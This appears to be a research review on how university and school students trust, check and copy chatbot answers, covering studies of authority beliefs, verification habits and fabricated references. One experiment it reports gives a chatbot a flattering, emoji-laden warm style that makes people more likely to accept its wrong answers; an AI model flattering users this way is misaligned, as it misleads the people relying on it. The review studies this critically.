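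Students who consulted GPT-5.4 without the prompts got 72.4% of the questions right, compared with 65.8% for those working alone, but they also accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations. A chatbot can therefore raise students' overall scores even when they adopt most of its mistakes, so a higher score isn't evidence that they can recognise a wrong answer.

Their confidence also rose, but mostly in line with their accuracy. Students working alone ended with an average confidence of 68.4 out of 100, 2.6 points above their accuracy. Those with GPT-5.4 averaged 76.1, 3.7 points above theirs. If we treat confidence as a percentage chance of being right, the chatbot increased their metacognitive bias (the gap between confidence and accuracy) by only about one point. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, where the advice was nearly always wrong, the increase was more than 60 points.

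Among all the students who used GPT-5.4, those who were more confident in their final answers tended to accept more of its incorrect advice. The correlation was 0.29, close to the 0.32 between metacognitive bias and incorrect information in Urban and colleagues' experiment. Confidence isn't the same as metacognitive bias, since a confident student can be right. Students in Ren's experiment also rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so persuasive wrong answers may have made them confident, rather than confidence leading them to accept wrong answers.

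Ren's figures seem inconsistent, however. If the chatbot were right on 66 of 100 questions and wrong on 34, students without the prompts would accept its wrong advice on 21, at the reported rate of 62.4%. Ren also reports that their final answers matched the chatbot's on 59% of all questions, which leaves 38 on which they accepted correct advice. Even if they answered correctly every time they rejected wrong advice, they would get only 51 questions right, far fewer than the 72 Ren reports. Ren may have calculated one of the rates from only some of the questions, but the paper's definitions don't include such a restriction. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 62.4% deserves less confidence than a sample of this size would normally justify.

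The results of a trial with medical students differed from those of the essay experiment. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave some of 111 novices correct AI explanations and others misleading ones. The misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, but the correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence also wasn't a reliable sign of whether their answers were right.

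The results don't contradict each other, because Teng and colleagues varied whether the AI was right, while Urban and colleagues varied whether students had an AI assistant. The tasks also differed in how students could avoid a mistake. A medical student has to settle on a diagnosis, and a misleading explanation may push them towards the wrong one. An essay writer who doubts the claim that the 1918 flu began in Spain can leave it out and still have plenty to write about.

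## Authority beliefs in interviews, classrooms and surveys

The regressions in *ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info* linked students' epistemic beliefs to the errors in their essays, but the direction of the link remains unclear. Interviews can't determine the direction, but they can show how a student's beliefs about authority shape a decision about an answer. Rind and colleagues interviewed 13 undergraduates at a university in northern Oman, first for 30 to 120 minutes each and later for another 20 to 40. They asked the students, in connection with ChatGPT, how certain knowledge is, whether people can attain it, where it comes from and what justifies it. They had finished by June 2025 and did not specify which version of ChatGPT the students used.

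### Four types of student in Oman

The researchers sorted the students into four types. The five "naïve believers" treated ChatGPT much as they would a teacher or a textbook. Hina, a computer science student, said it was "like a teacher to me". Zara trusted it because experts had made it and "must have programmed it to always be correct". Both thought their upbringing had influenced this. Zara's school taught her that everything in the textbook was true, and Hina's family didn't question experts or elders. These students fit the first of the two predictions about belief in authority, that students who see ChatGPT as an authority will adopt more of its errors.

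Seema, another naïve believer, had copied a wrong answer into an assignment and didn't realise until her teacher pointed it out. Yet she told the interviewers she didn't think ChatGPT would make mistakes. Even a teacher's correction may not change a student's general view of the chatbot.

The two "over-reliant users" mostly talked about workload. Murtaza said he had so many assignments that "I don't have time to cross-check everything", and Fareen turned to ChatGPT when she was under pressure. Students like these could include errors in their essays without having any particular belief about authority. But either of them could also have been classed as a naïve believer. Murtaza said that he saw ChatGPT as an expert because of his family's respect for expertise, and Fareen saw no need to check its answers because it "explains things so well".

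The four "strategic sceptics" trusted ChatGPT for only some tasks. Eassa used it to debug code but doubted it on complex algorithms. Imran used it for an overview of a topic but went to primary sources for detailed analysis. The two "critical evaluators", Farah and Isra, said they always compared its answers with journal articles or other reliable sources.

Rind and colleagues see these six students as having more mature beliefs about knowledge, but some of them may also have been following authority. Eassa thought he questioned ChatGPT because his professors always stressed testing and validating solutions. Farah similarly said that her professors had emphasised evidence. A student who checks because a professor told her to fits the second prediction, that belief in authority protects students from a chatbot's errors.

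The types also differed in how far the students had got in their degrees:

| Type | Second year | Third year | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve believers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Over-reliant users | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic sceptics | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical evaluators | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All four final-year students were among the six who checked. If year of study made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, though that figure is a rough guide because Rind and colleagues deliberately chose students with a range of outlooks. University may teach students to check, or less careful students may drop out before their final year. Subject could also matter, since six of the seven more trusting students were studying English, compared with two of the six who checked.

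The researchers defined the types by both beliefs and behaviour, which is a bigger problem for choosing between the predictions. A student who checked everything ChatGPT wrote because she revered her teachers would not clearly fit any of the types.

### What Finnish student teachers did with ChatGPT

In *Generative AI highlights the contrast between students' dualistic epistemic practices*, Härkki, Thorström and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 reports by 29 student teachers in Finland. Working in groups of two or three, the students chose a topic in education and designed a survey about it with help from ChatGPT 3.5. Their lecturers had explained that ChatGPT predicts words and isn't a search engine, and had repeatedly told them to verify everything it wrote. The students had to show in their reports how they had used it, for example by putting its text in a different colour.

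Three researchers labelled passages in the reports according to how each group instructed ChatGPT, what the group was trying to achieve and what it did with the answer. The typical pattern was "ask and accept as such", in which a group asked once and copied the answer into its report. Some groups added to or modified the answer, and some rejected it and gave up. Only two groups asked for more detail in longer exchanges. Only two groups wrote that ChatGPT's answers needed checking, though three others were concerned about missing references.

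One group asked ChatGPT whether the group's research question was good and reported the answer, "Yes, it is". Another asked what "multi-material crafts" meant in basic education but apparently didn't mention Finland, although the subject is specific to Finnish schools. A third group wrote that "in a novice student teacher's eyes, it looks quite true". One group did look up a source ChatGPT had given and found that it didn't exist.

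Härkki and colleagues compared these practices with Perry's nine-position scheme and concluded that most students worked in a dualistic way. But dualism covers only the first two positions, and in their discussion the researchers place many of the reports around positions 1 to 4. At position 4, students trust their own judgement. One group, for example, couldn't check ChatGPT's sources but used its ideas anyway because they seemed good. This is closer to personal justification than to belief in authority, and it could lead students to accept just as many errors.

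The coding also makes dualism easy to find. Copying an answer could count as dualism because it suggested that students saw ChatGPT as all-knowing. Writing that one should "be critical" without giving a reason could also count, because the researchers took it as parroting the teacher. A group might have done both because it was short of time or not very interested. Härkki and colleagues acknowledge that time and motivation could have affected the results, and say that they were identifying practices rather than beliefs. Some groups may also have checked answers without mentioning it.

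Still, the results don't fit the second prediction well. If deference to teachers protects students, repeated instructions to verify everything should have had a visible effect, but most reports show no sign of one. Perhaps these students didn't defer to their lecturers much. Or perhaps they assumed their lecturers approved of ChatGPT because the assignment required them to use it.

### Trusting the teacher more than the chatbot

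Research on nursing students gives better support for the second prediction. *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students' experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 qualitative studies with a total of 436 students. In one of these studies, which used focus groups with 23 undergraduates in Turkey, a student complained about constantly having to verify ChatGPT's information, and added, "But when the teacher tells us, we accept it as true." This student has much the same respect for teachers as Hina but doesn't extend it to the chatbot.

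Du and colleagues write that students generally trust teachers more than AI. That is plausible, but they give only one quotation that directly compares trust in the two. The burden of checking has somewhat broader support, as it was a theme in four of the 18 studies. Students who accept whatever a teacher says will also accept the teacher's mistakes, such as the belief that the Spanish flu began in Spain.

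Students who trust teachers more than AI don't necessarily ask them for help. A postgraduate in another of the Turkish studies said that ChatGPT was "not a real supervisor" but used it for guidance because real ones were hard to reach. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports something similar from eight students who compared explanations by humans and by AI. They trusted human experts highly but relied on them little, partly because they feared being judged. They relied more on AI, which they trusted less, because it was easy to reach and they could use it anonymously.

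Eight students are too few to show how common this is, but it complicates the second prediction. A student who is in awe of her professor may be especially reluctant to ask him a basic question, and may ask ChatGPT instead. Her belief in authority would then lower her trust in the chatbot, but it would reduce the errors in her essay only if she went on to consult a source she did trust, such as the course textbook.

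### Ignorance about AI or belief in authority?

Zara trusts ChatGPT because she believes that experts are reliable and that they can program a chatbot to always be right. The second belief is a mistake about technology. Someone could correct it without changing her respect for experts, and she might then stop counting ChatGPT as an authority.

*When ignorance induces reliance* (2026), in *Public Understanding of Science*, examines how people's knowledge of generative AI affects their decisions about health and, as its title suggests, links ignorance with reliance. Similarly, students in the Edinburgh survey who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less. If ignorance is the main problem, some of what looks like belief in authority in interviews may just be a misunderstanding of how chatbots work.

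The Finnish reports suggest that explaining how ChatGPT works may not be enough. Those students had heard that it predicts words, and most copied its answers anyway. But a few lessons may not have given them much understanding, and students who know that a source is unreliable may still not have time to check it. Health decisions may also differ from coursework, because people have more reason to be careful about their own bodies than about an assignment.

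### Surveys of beliefs and chatbot use

Questionnaires can reach far more students, but few have measured both belief in authority and trust in a chatbot. *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar, 2026) surveyed 1,048 physics students at an American university in spring 2026 and found a very weak link between their beliefs about science and what they wanted from a chatbot. The students first filled in a questionnaire on those beliefs, in which higher scores mean more sophisticated beliefs. Then, before using a custom-built chatbot, they said whether they wanted it to give direct answers (about 40%), guide them with hints and questions (8%), or guide them first and give the answer if they got stuck (52%).

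Students who wanted guidance first and answers later scored 69.7% on average, compared with 67.9% for those who wanted direct answers. The difference in total scores among the three groups was significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.034), but the researchers ran six such tests, one on the total and one on each of five scales. If six tests are independent and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is

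1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

To allow for this, they also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.0083, which none of the six results met. The closest was the scale on whether scientific knowledge changes, at p = 0.009. That scale was also the least reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.13, which for three items means an average correlation of only about 0.05, so the items hardly measured the same thing.

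With over a thousand students, the study would very likely have detected a sizeable link. Preferences accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in total scores, whereas beliefs accounted for 12% of the variation in errors in the essay experiment. However, the questionnaire had no scale for justification by authority. The closest scale measured whether students saw learning as absorbing information or working things out, and it showed no significant difference among the groups. Students can also want a direct answer without trusting it, so the study is weak evidence for or against either prediction.

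Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar also summarise three earlier studies. Brändle and colleagues compared early and late adopters of AI and found no significant correlation between beliefs and AI use. Urhahne and colleagues asked students about ChatGPT itself and found that those who thought it offered diverse ways to justify claims used it more. Sin found that people who believed more strongly in relying on authority for knowledge were more familiar with AI, and that this familiarity predicted more frequent and more serious use.

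Of these surveys, Sin's comes closest to supporting the first prediction, but only indirectly. When one thing predicts another only through a third, the effect is the product of the two links, so two links of 0.3 would give an effect of 0.09. Frequent use also isn't the same as trust, let alone uptake of errors. People in Sin's study who disliked ambiguity used AI more often even though they thought problems with it were more likely.

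Each prediction describes how some students reason. The first has more detailed support, though most of it comes from five students on one campus. The evidence for the second is one remark in a focus group and a few students who credit their professors for their habit of checking. None of these surveys or interviews compared the number of errors in students' work with a measure of their belief in authority.

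### Is it culture?

Rind and colleagues attribute part of the naïve believers' trust to Omani schools, which have traditionally emphasised authority and memorisation. Zara and Hina's comments fit this explanation. But all 13 students, including the ones who checked everything, were at the same university in Oman, so a shared national culture can't explain why they differed. Isra's family encouraged her to question things, and Mahmood's taught him to respect diverse opinions. If upbringing matters, differences between families in Oman may matter as much as differences between Oman and other countries.

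The evidence on upbringing is also weak. Students offered it as a guess, with phrases such as "I think that's why" and "Maybe that's why", and people are often poor judges of where their habits come from. There was no comparison group in another country, though the Finnish student teachers provide a very rough one. They were training for a profession with a lot of autonomy, in a research-based programme, and most of them copied ChatGPT's answers too. The tasks and methods were too different for a proper comparison, but the result doesn't suggest that schooling based on authority is the main reason students copy.

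Many of the other studies also cover a single country. In *Mind and Machines*, Li, Zhang and colleagues spoke to 26 students at universities in Beijing, and *Exploring the Relationship Between Pre-Service Science Teachers' Epistemological Beliefs and Attitudes* (2025) covers trainee teachers in Turkey. Such studies can show that a pattern exists in one country, but not that the local culture caused it.

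In *Empathy and epistemic beliefs empower critical, culturally responsive ChatGPT integration*, Sahar (2025) compared survey responses from 239 students of English in Malaysia and Indonesia. Students with more empathy had more positive perceptions of ChatGPT. Beliefs about knowledge on the internet helped explain this link only in the Indonesian group, a result Sahar attributes to a culture of critical literacy.

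Sahar tested whether the countries differ but assumed the reason. Testing the cultural explanation would also have required measuring critical literacy and showing that it accounted for the gap. The difference between the countries may not even be real. If the beliefs played the same part in both countries, and the survey had a 50% chance of detecting it in each, then half the time the result would be significant in only one country. The outcome measured was also students' perceptions of ChatGPT, which could be positive because they enjoy using it.

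Broad cultural labels have not explained students' epistemic beliefs well. Song and Choi (2026), in *A three-level meta-analysis of the association between students' epistemic cognition and learning*, discuss the common idea that students in collectivist societies defer to authority while those in individualist societies question it, and cite research in which learners in Taipei and Singapore held both sophisticated and naïve beliefs. Students within one country can also face conflicting influences. South Korea has a tradition of great respect for teachers, a curriculum that promotes inquiry and an entrance exam that rewards memorisation. The meta-analysis covers Korean schoolchildren and does not examine chatbots, but it gives good reason to be wary of explaining a student's trust in ChatGPT by nationality.

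### Fixed types or changing habits

Some of the evidence suggests that students' behaviour changes with the task, although names such as "naïve believer" make them sound like fixed types. Strategic sceptics vary their behaviour this way by definition. Mahmood thought ChatGPT was great for planning lessons but preferred journals and policy archives for questions about policy. Bouyzourn and Birch also found that students' trust depended on what they were using ChatGPT for. In the survey that found three profiles, the Inconsistent students doubted AI in general but trusted particular answers.

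A single piece of coursework can contain more than one type of behaviour. The Finnish group that asked ChatGPT to approve its research question also wrote that the chatbot's suggestions "didn't cancel our need to ponder the concepts". Härkki and colleagues associate the request with the bottom of Perry's scheme and the comment with position 4. Different members may have made the request and the comment, but one person could easily do both.

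Ståhl found that how students justified a claim depended more on who was speaking than on the type of information. Song and Choi cite a review of 19 studies which found that students' beliefs about knowledge were related across subjects but also differed between them. A student who generally leans towards authority may therefore do so strongly in physics and hardly at all in literature.

Rind and colleagues interviewed everyone twice, but they used the second interview to cross-check the first, not to find out whether students had changed type. They also relied on students' own descriptions. When Farah says she always checks, she may have a stable habit, or she may be remembering the times she did. Murtaza might check far more in a week with no deadlines.

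A better test would follow the same students through several assignments and record how often they checked ChatGPT's answers. If checking on one task correlated at 0.2 with checking on another, a student's average over four tasks would have a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of only 0.5. Researchers would need 16 tasks per student to reach 0.8, a common standard for a good questionnaire.

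## How students check answers and which errors get through

Counting how often students check ChatGPT's answers does not show whether their checks could find the errors. A student who wonders whether the 1918 influenza really began in Spain might reread the answer, ask ChatGPT if it is sure, open a textbook or ask a tutor. All of these feel like checking, but only using the textbook or asking the tutor is verification, because it tests the answer against something other than ChatGPT's own answers.

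### What each check can find

The table compares six common checks. The entries are judgements about what a careful student could find, not measured success rates.

| Check | Verification? | Invented reference | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Wrong detail | Misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing with what they know | Yes, but limited | Rarely | Only if they have read the source | If they know the fact | If they know the topic well |
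| Rereading for consistency | No | No | No | Only if the answer contradicts itself | No |
| Asking the chatbot again | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Requesting references | Only once they open them | By looking them up | By reading them | By reading them | By reading around the claim |
| Searching elsewhere | Yes | Usually | By reading the source | Usually | By reading around the claim |
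| Asking a peer or tutor | Yes, unless that person used the same chatbot | If the person looks it up | If the person knows the source | If the person knows the fact | Often, with a good tutor |

Students can quickly compare an answer with what they already know, but this check is only as reliable as their knowledge. A student who knows little more than the name "Spanish flu" may become more confident in the claim about Spain after making the comparison. Rereading the answer doesn't help either, because nothing else in it contradicts the claim.

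Asking a chatbot the same question again can expose details it has little basis for, because they may change from one answer to the next. A change is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which version is right. Common misconceptions are more stable, so asking again is less likely to expose them. If a chatbot makes a false claim in 80% of its answers, the claim will appear in three answers in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), compared with less than 1% of the time for a claim it makes in 20% of its answers.

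Repetition is a more useful check for references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten language models the same requests three times each. When a model gave the same reference at least twice for one request, the reference was real 88.9% of the time. Works cited by at least three models were real 95.6% of the time. Comparing different chatbots' answers is still a weak form of verification, since the chatbots may make the same mistakes.

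Requesting references can add errors. Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. These models had no web search, so they generated any references from their training. A student who requests references as a check but never looks them up could end up with an invented source attached to a false claim.

Students can in principle find every kind of error by searching elsewhere or asking a person. But a search to check one sentence usually won't reveal what the answer left out, while a tutor who knows what a complete answer looks like may notice the omission without being asked.

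### How often references are wrong

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time, for six short literature reviews on three mental disorders. They then searched Google Scholar and other databases for all 176 references (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025).

| Topic | References | Invented | Real, with an error | Entirely correct |
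|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

In total, 99 references (56%) had something wrong with them, although the paper's abstract gives the share as nearly two-thirds. GPT-4o invented far more references on the two less familiar disorders than on depression. The references came from only six reviews, so other reviews might give different rates, but the pattern fits other evidence that chatbots are less reliable on obscure subjects.

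GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a code that leads to a publication's page, for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these DOIs led to a real but unrelated article. A student who clicked and saw a journal's website might stop checking. To catch the error, they would have to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

In Naser's 2026 study, the share of references classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models weren't always better, since the older Claude Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate (48.8%) than Haiku 4.5. All ten models fabricated more when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, which is a problem for students whose lecturers want up-to-date sources.

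These rates are probably somewhat too high. The main analysis counted a reference as fabricated unless it closely matched a database record, but when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that matched less closely, 71 turned out to be real. Most of the models tested were also small or inexpensive, and none could search the web.

Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports tests of models that could search. In the larger test, 4.2% of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't work, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second test, of ten older systems, 3% to 13% of links led to pages that had probably never existed.

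A dead link doesn't prove that the chatbot made up the address. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which writes long reports from many web sources, were dead, but an internet archive held old copies of roughly two-thirds of those pages. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. Chatbots may therefore soon give students few broken links, but a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

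Faulty references get past experienced readers too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 published papers on computing education. One reference combined the title of a real 2023 paper with entirely wrong authors and a page number on which no paper began. A student who searched only for the title would find the real paper and probably accept the reference. An automated check might accept it too, because under Naser's scoring a perfect title and the right year are just enough for a reference to count as real, even if the authors are wrong.

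Fabricated references are still rare in published work. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a system that examined 2.2 million citations in published papers and flagged 2,530, about one in 870, because their details didn't match any record. This is far below the rates at which chatbots fabricate references, perhaps because authors catch most of the fabricated ones or mostly find their references in other ways.

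### What observers saw students do

Researchers have rarely watched students check a chatbot's answers during ordinary coursework. Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, did so at the University of Leicester's medical school between January and March 2024. They observed 45 students in seven sessions on neurology and pharmacology, collected 114 screenshots of ChatGPT conversations and held four focus groups. Most of the students used ChatGPT-3.5.

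In each session, small groups worked through clinical cases and answered questions in a digital workbook. They could leave once a tutor had reviewed their finished answers, which gave them a reason to work fast. Some pasted the questions into ChatGPT and then pasted its answers into the workbook. The researchers rarely saw anyone compare an answer with another source, although students knew that ChatGPT made mistakes.

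Students used ChatGPT mainly when they were stuck, so they consulted it most on the topics where they were least able to recognise an error. ChatGPT once wrongly described the binding of protamine, a drug that counteracts the blood thinner heparin, as reversible. Students noticed only because a lecture had covered the correct mechanism. More often, its answers were incomplete, which is harder to notice without knowing what should be there.

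One student checked ChatGPT's answers at first but stopped because it had "matched with the slides pretty much every time". This reasoning is sensible for topics the slides covered, but the student couldn't make the same comparison for other topics, where the answers most needed checking.

Groups that worked closely together used ChatGPT less and often debated its answers. A debate counts as verification if someone brings in outside knowledge, but a group in which nobody knows the subject may agree on a wrong answer. The tutor, who reviewed every answer, was the more dependable safeguard. Students writing essays at home have no such review until a marker reads the finished work.

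Taylor and colleagues judged that students "rarely" checked answers, but did not count the checks. They couldn't see when a student silently compared an answer with what they remembered from a lecture. Two of the observers were also the students' own tutors, whose presence may have made the students more careful than usual. ChatGPT has improved greatly since early 2024, so students today would see fewer errors in a similar session.

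### What students say they do

Students describe more checking than the Leicester researchers saw. *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* reports interviews with 21 upper secondary students in south-west China, aged 15 to 18, held between April and June 2025. All 21 said they compared AI answers with what they already knew, and 17 said they also used outside sources. The figures don't show how often students did either.

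The students usually relied on their own knowledge first. One noticed immediately that an explanation mixed up the two main stages of photosynthesis, because the student had memorised the process. Those with weaker backgrounds said they could spot only obvious errors. If they were still unsure, students typically went to a textbook, then to reputable websites, and finally to a teacher or a strong classmate when the matter was important. One would write down the chatbot's explanation of anything likely to be in the college entrance exam and ask a teacher about it the next day.

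Belief in authority sometimes protects students from a chatbot's errors when they check its answers. One student trusted her chemistry teacher more than the AI because the teacher had 20 years of experience, so she doubted any answer that conflicted with what the teacher said. This works well when the teacher has covered the topic, but it gives the student no reason to doubt a claim about something the teacher has never mentioned.

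Deadlines disrupted these habits. One student said that with work due the next day, "I simply don't have time to check", and expected the teacher to point out any mistakes. Another put question marks beside unchecked passages but usually forgot to return to them. This student had once asked a chatbot the same physics question three times and received three different answers. Students may therefore submit unchecked work even when they know from experience that chatbot answers can be unreliable.

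Choi, Bak and colleagues, in *College Students’ Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, interviewed 25 American students between April and June 2023. Most were studying information science and used ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers identified five rules of thumb that the students used to judge its answers:

- Other people recommend the chatbot, for example on LinkedIn.
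- The answer matches other sources, such as Google results, a classmate's answer or an expert's opinion.
- The answer fits what the student already believes.
- The answer works when tested, or meets the instructions for the assignment.
- The chatbot gives a similar answer to a slightly different prompt.

The recommendation does not test the answer itself. Students can verify an answer by comparing it with other sources or by testing it, for example by running code or redoing a sum with a calculator. Checking that it meets the assignment's instructions does little to establish whether it is true, since an essay can answer the question in the required format and still wrongly say that the pandemic started in Spain.

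In interviews, American students said they checked more when the task mattered, when they had time and when a professor had stressed the need. They preferred to check things with a clear answer, such as names, references and code. Greater trust in the chatbot made them check less. One student described doing "a quick look through" on familiar topics but verifying anything completely new. The Leicester students mostly used ChatGPT on material they didn't know, yet rarely cross-checked its answers. The American students may have exaggerated, since it is easier to describe checking in an interview than to do it while completing a workbook, but the two groups also differed in subject and country.

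Checking took time, and ChatGPT often gave no sources to check. Both obstacles came up repeatedly, but the second is smaller now that many chatbots link to their sources.

Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey of senior computer engineering students suggests that students often say they have detected an error without consulting an outside source. Of 96 useful comments on how they identified hallucinations, 46% described what the researchers counted as verification. About 70% of those involved other sources or tests, and the rest involved questioning the same model, which this report does not count as verification. By this report's definition, only about a third of all the comments described verification. More than half described an impression, for example that the answer seemed illogical, too general or padded with detail. Students who rely on such impressions can catch nonsense, but they have little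 reason to check a false claim that is fluently written.

The word "verification" can also mislead in questionnaires. *The perceived impact of artificial intelligence on academic learning* (Dogaru, Pisică and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 84 students at a technical university in Bucharest in March 2024. Students who reported more structured prompting on familiar topics tended to score higher on "verification behavior", with a correlation of 0.38. The researchers conclude that teaching students to write structured prompts may help them verify answers.

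But the verification score combines only two items: whether students ask ChatGPT to explain in detail when unsure, and whether they find it helpful for understanding concepts. A student could get full marks without opening another source. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same score to measure "learning gains and dependence". The correlation therefore shows little more than that students who have detailed exchanges with ChatGPT about familiar topics also ask it for detailed explanations. The two items are also not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.58). In a more relevant comparison from the survey, students reported that when unsure of an answer, they consulted other sources about as often as they asked ChatGPT to justify it.

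### An experiment with a search button

An experiment can record both what people check and whether they end up with the right answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recruited 199 adults through Prolific for *The Decision to Verify*. The participants were not specifically students, and their average age was 46. Each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country in South America has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil.

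Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers had prepared the answers so that each participant saw three correct and three incorrect ones. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button to search Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

About half of the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers in a warm style, which added an "Amazing question!" opening, emojis, emotional language and a friendly offer to continue. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the difference in style was noticeable but not extreme.

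The statistical model implies that when the neutral chatbot was wrong, a typical participant had only about a 15% to 20% chance of answering a typical question correctly, less than the 25% chance from picking one of the four options at random. The average over all six questions was probably somewhat higher, because some were much easier than others.

The table shows how several measures relate to accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. It uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, a person with a 20% chance of being right has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.51 raises the chance to about 27%, and multiplying them by 0.69 lowers it to about 15%.

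| Difference between participants or answers | Odds of being right multiplied by | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking the question harder for the chatbot* | 2.48 | < 0.001 |
| More chatbot literacy* | 1.51 | 0.012 |
| More confidence in the answer* | 1.46 | 0.012 |
| More visits to other AI sources* | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| More visits to non-AI pages* | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 0.75 | 0.35 |
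| More trust in chatbots* | 0.69 | 0.028 |
| More familiarity with the topic* | 0.64 | 0.005 |

\* One standard deviation higher.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Those with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when it was wrong, with no clear difference when it was right. Literacy was measured by how familiar participants said they were with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". Familiarity with these terms may reflect wider knowledge or education, so the result doesn't show that teaching people the terms would help them.

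Surprisingly, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with the topic tended to be less accurate. A little knowledge may have made a common wrong answer look right.

Warmth had a less certain effect. For a typical question, a typical participant had an estimated chance of about 35% of choosing the neutral chatbot's wrong answer and 53% of choosing the warm chatbot's. Yet the warm style didn't clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because many people who rejected the chatbot's answer chose another wrong option.

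The simplest reading of Yazan and colleagues' results is that a warm style makes people somewhat more likely to accept any answer from a chatbot. The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was 0.72 on the model's scale when the chatbot was wrong and 0.66 when it was right. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect for wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant.

### Why visiting pages may not correct an error

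Participants often checked the chatbot's answers. For each of the six questions, 82 of them opened at least one page that wasn't an AI source, while 63 never opened one for any question. Checking seemed to depend on personal habit, and participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. How often they checked an answer did not clearly depend on whether it was right.

Yet people who opened more non-AI pages weren't clearly more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A moderate benefit remains possible, since the 95% range for the odds of being accurate ran from about 0.8 to 1.4 times for each standard deviation of extra pages. The number of pages is also a poor measure of good checking, because people may stop after finding a clear answer on the first page, or open eight and get lost among conflicting claims.

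The questions were also unusually hard to check by searching. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers used the misleading answer that was most common in search results, so a participant could read a relevant page accurately and still keep the error. On plant biodiversity, the chatbot answered Venezuela instead of Colombia, and a Wikipedia list also ranked Venezuela higher. Another question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Many sources give 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access, but the researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a right.

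Seeing the chatbot's answer first may also have affected how people searched. Participants often said they looked for agreement between sources, but Yazan and colleagues think many treated one page that agreed with the chatbot as enough. A student who searches for "Spanish flu began in Spain" might accept the claim after finding one careless website that repeats it. Someone who searches for "where did the 1918 flu begin" has a better chance of finding the other theories. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which searching online about false news stories made people more likely to believe them.

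The chatbot's answers included working links, but these accounted for only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants opened. Students who are given references may therefore not read them.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI sources as an alternative way to verify answers. People who did so more often were more accurate across all the questions, but participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. This suggests that the advantage came from other differences between people rather than from the consultations. When the chatbot was wrong, consulting other AI sources wasn't significantly linked to accuracy either.

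Most claims in a student essay are easier to check than the questions in the experiment. A student could correct the claim about Spain with an ordinary encyclopedia article on the 1918 pandemic. The results apply better to subjects where reliable-looking sources disagree or a small difference in wording changes the answer.

### How many errors checking removes

To remove an error, a student must check the wrong claim, recognise that it is wrong and then correct it. No study has measured all three steps for student essays, so the following numbers are illustrative.

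Suppose students check 30% of the wrong claims, recognise 60% of the errors they check and correct 90% of those they recognise. The share they remove is

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 16%

Out of 1,000 wrong claims, students would check 300, recognise 180 as wrong and correct 162. Of the 838 that remained, they would have left 700 unchecked, checked 120 without finding the error, and noticed the error in 18 but not fixed it.

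| Change from the starting numbers | Errors removed |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Check 40% instead of 30% | 22% |
| Recognise 70% instead of 60% | 19% |
| Correct 100% instead of 90% | 18% |
| Check every wrong claim | 54% |
| Recognise every error checked | 27% |

Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them would double the result. Raising the lowest share helps most, since it has the most room to grow and each extra percentage point increases the result more. With these numbers, checking more claims would help most. If students already checked 90% of wrong claims but recognised only 30% of the errors, better recognition would help most.

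The stages may not be independent, however. Students who check only because a teacher tells them to may do it less well. Suppose students go from checking 30% of wrong claims to checking 60%, but recognise only 30% of the errors in the additional claims. They would then remove about 24% of all errors, not the 32% expected if the share removed had also doubled. Warnings and lessons that increase checking may therefore remove fewer errors than the increase in checking suggests.

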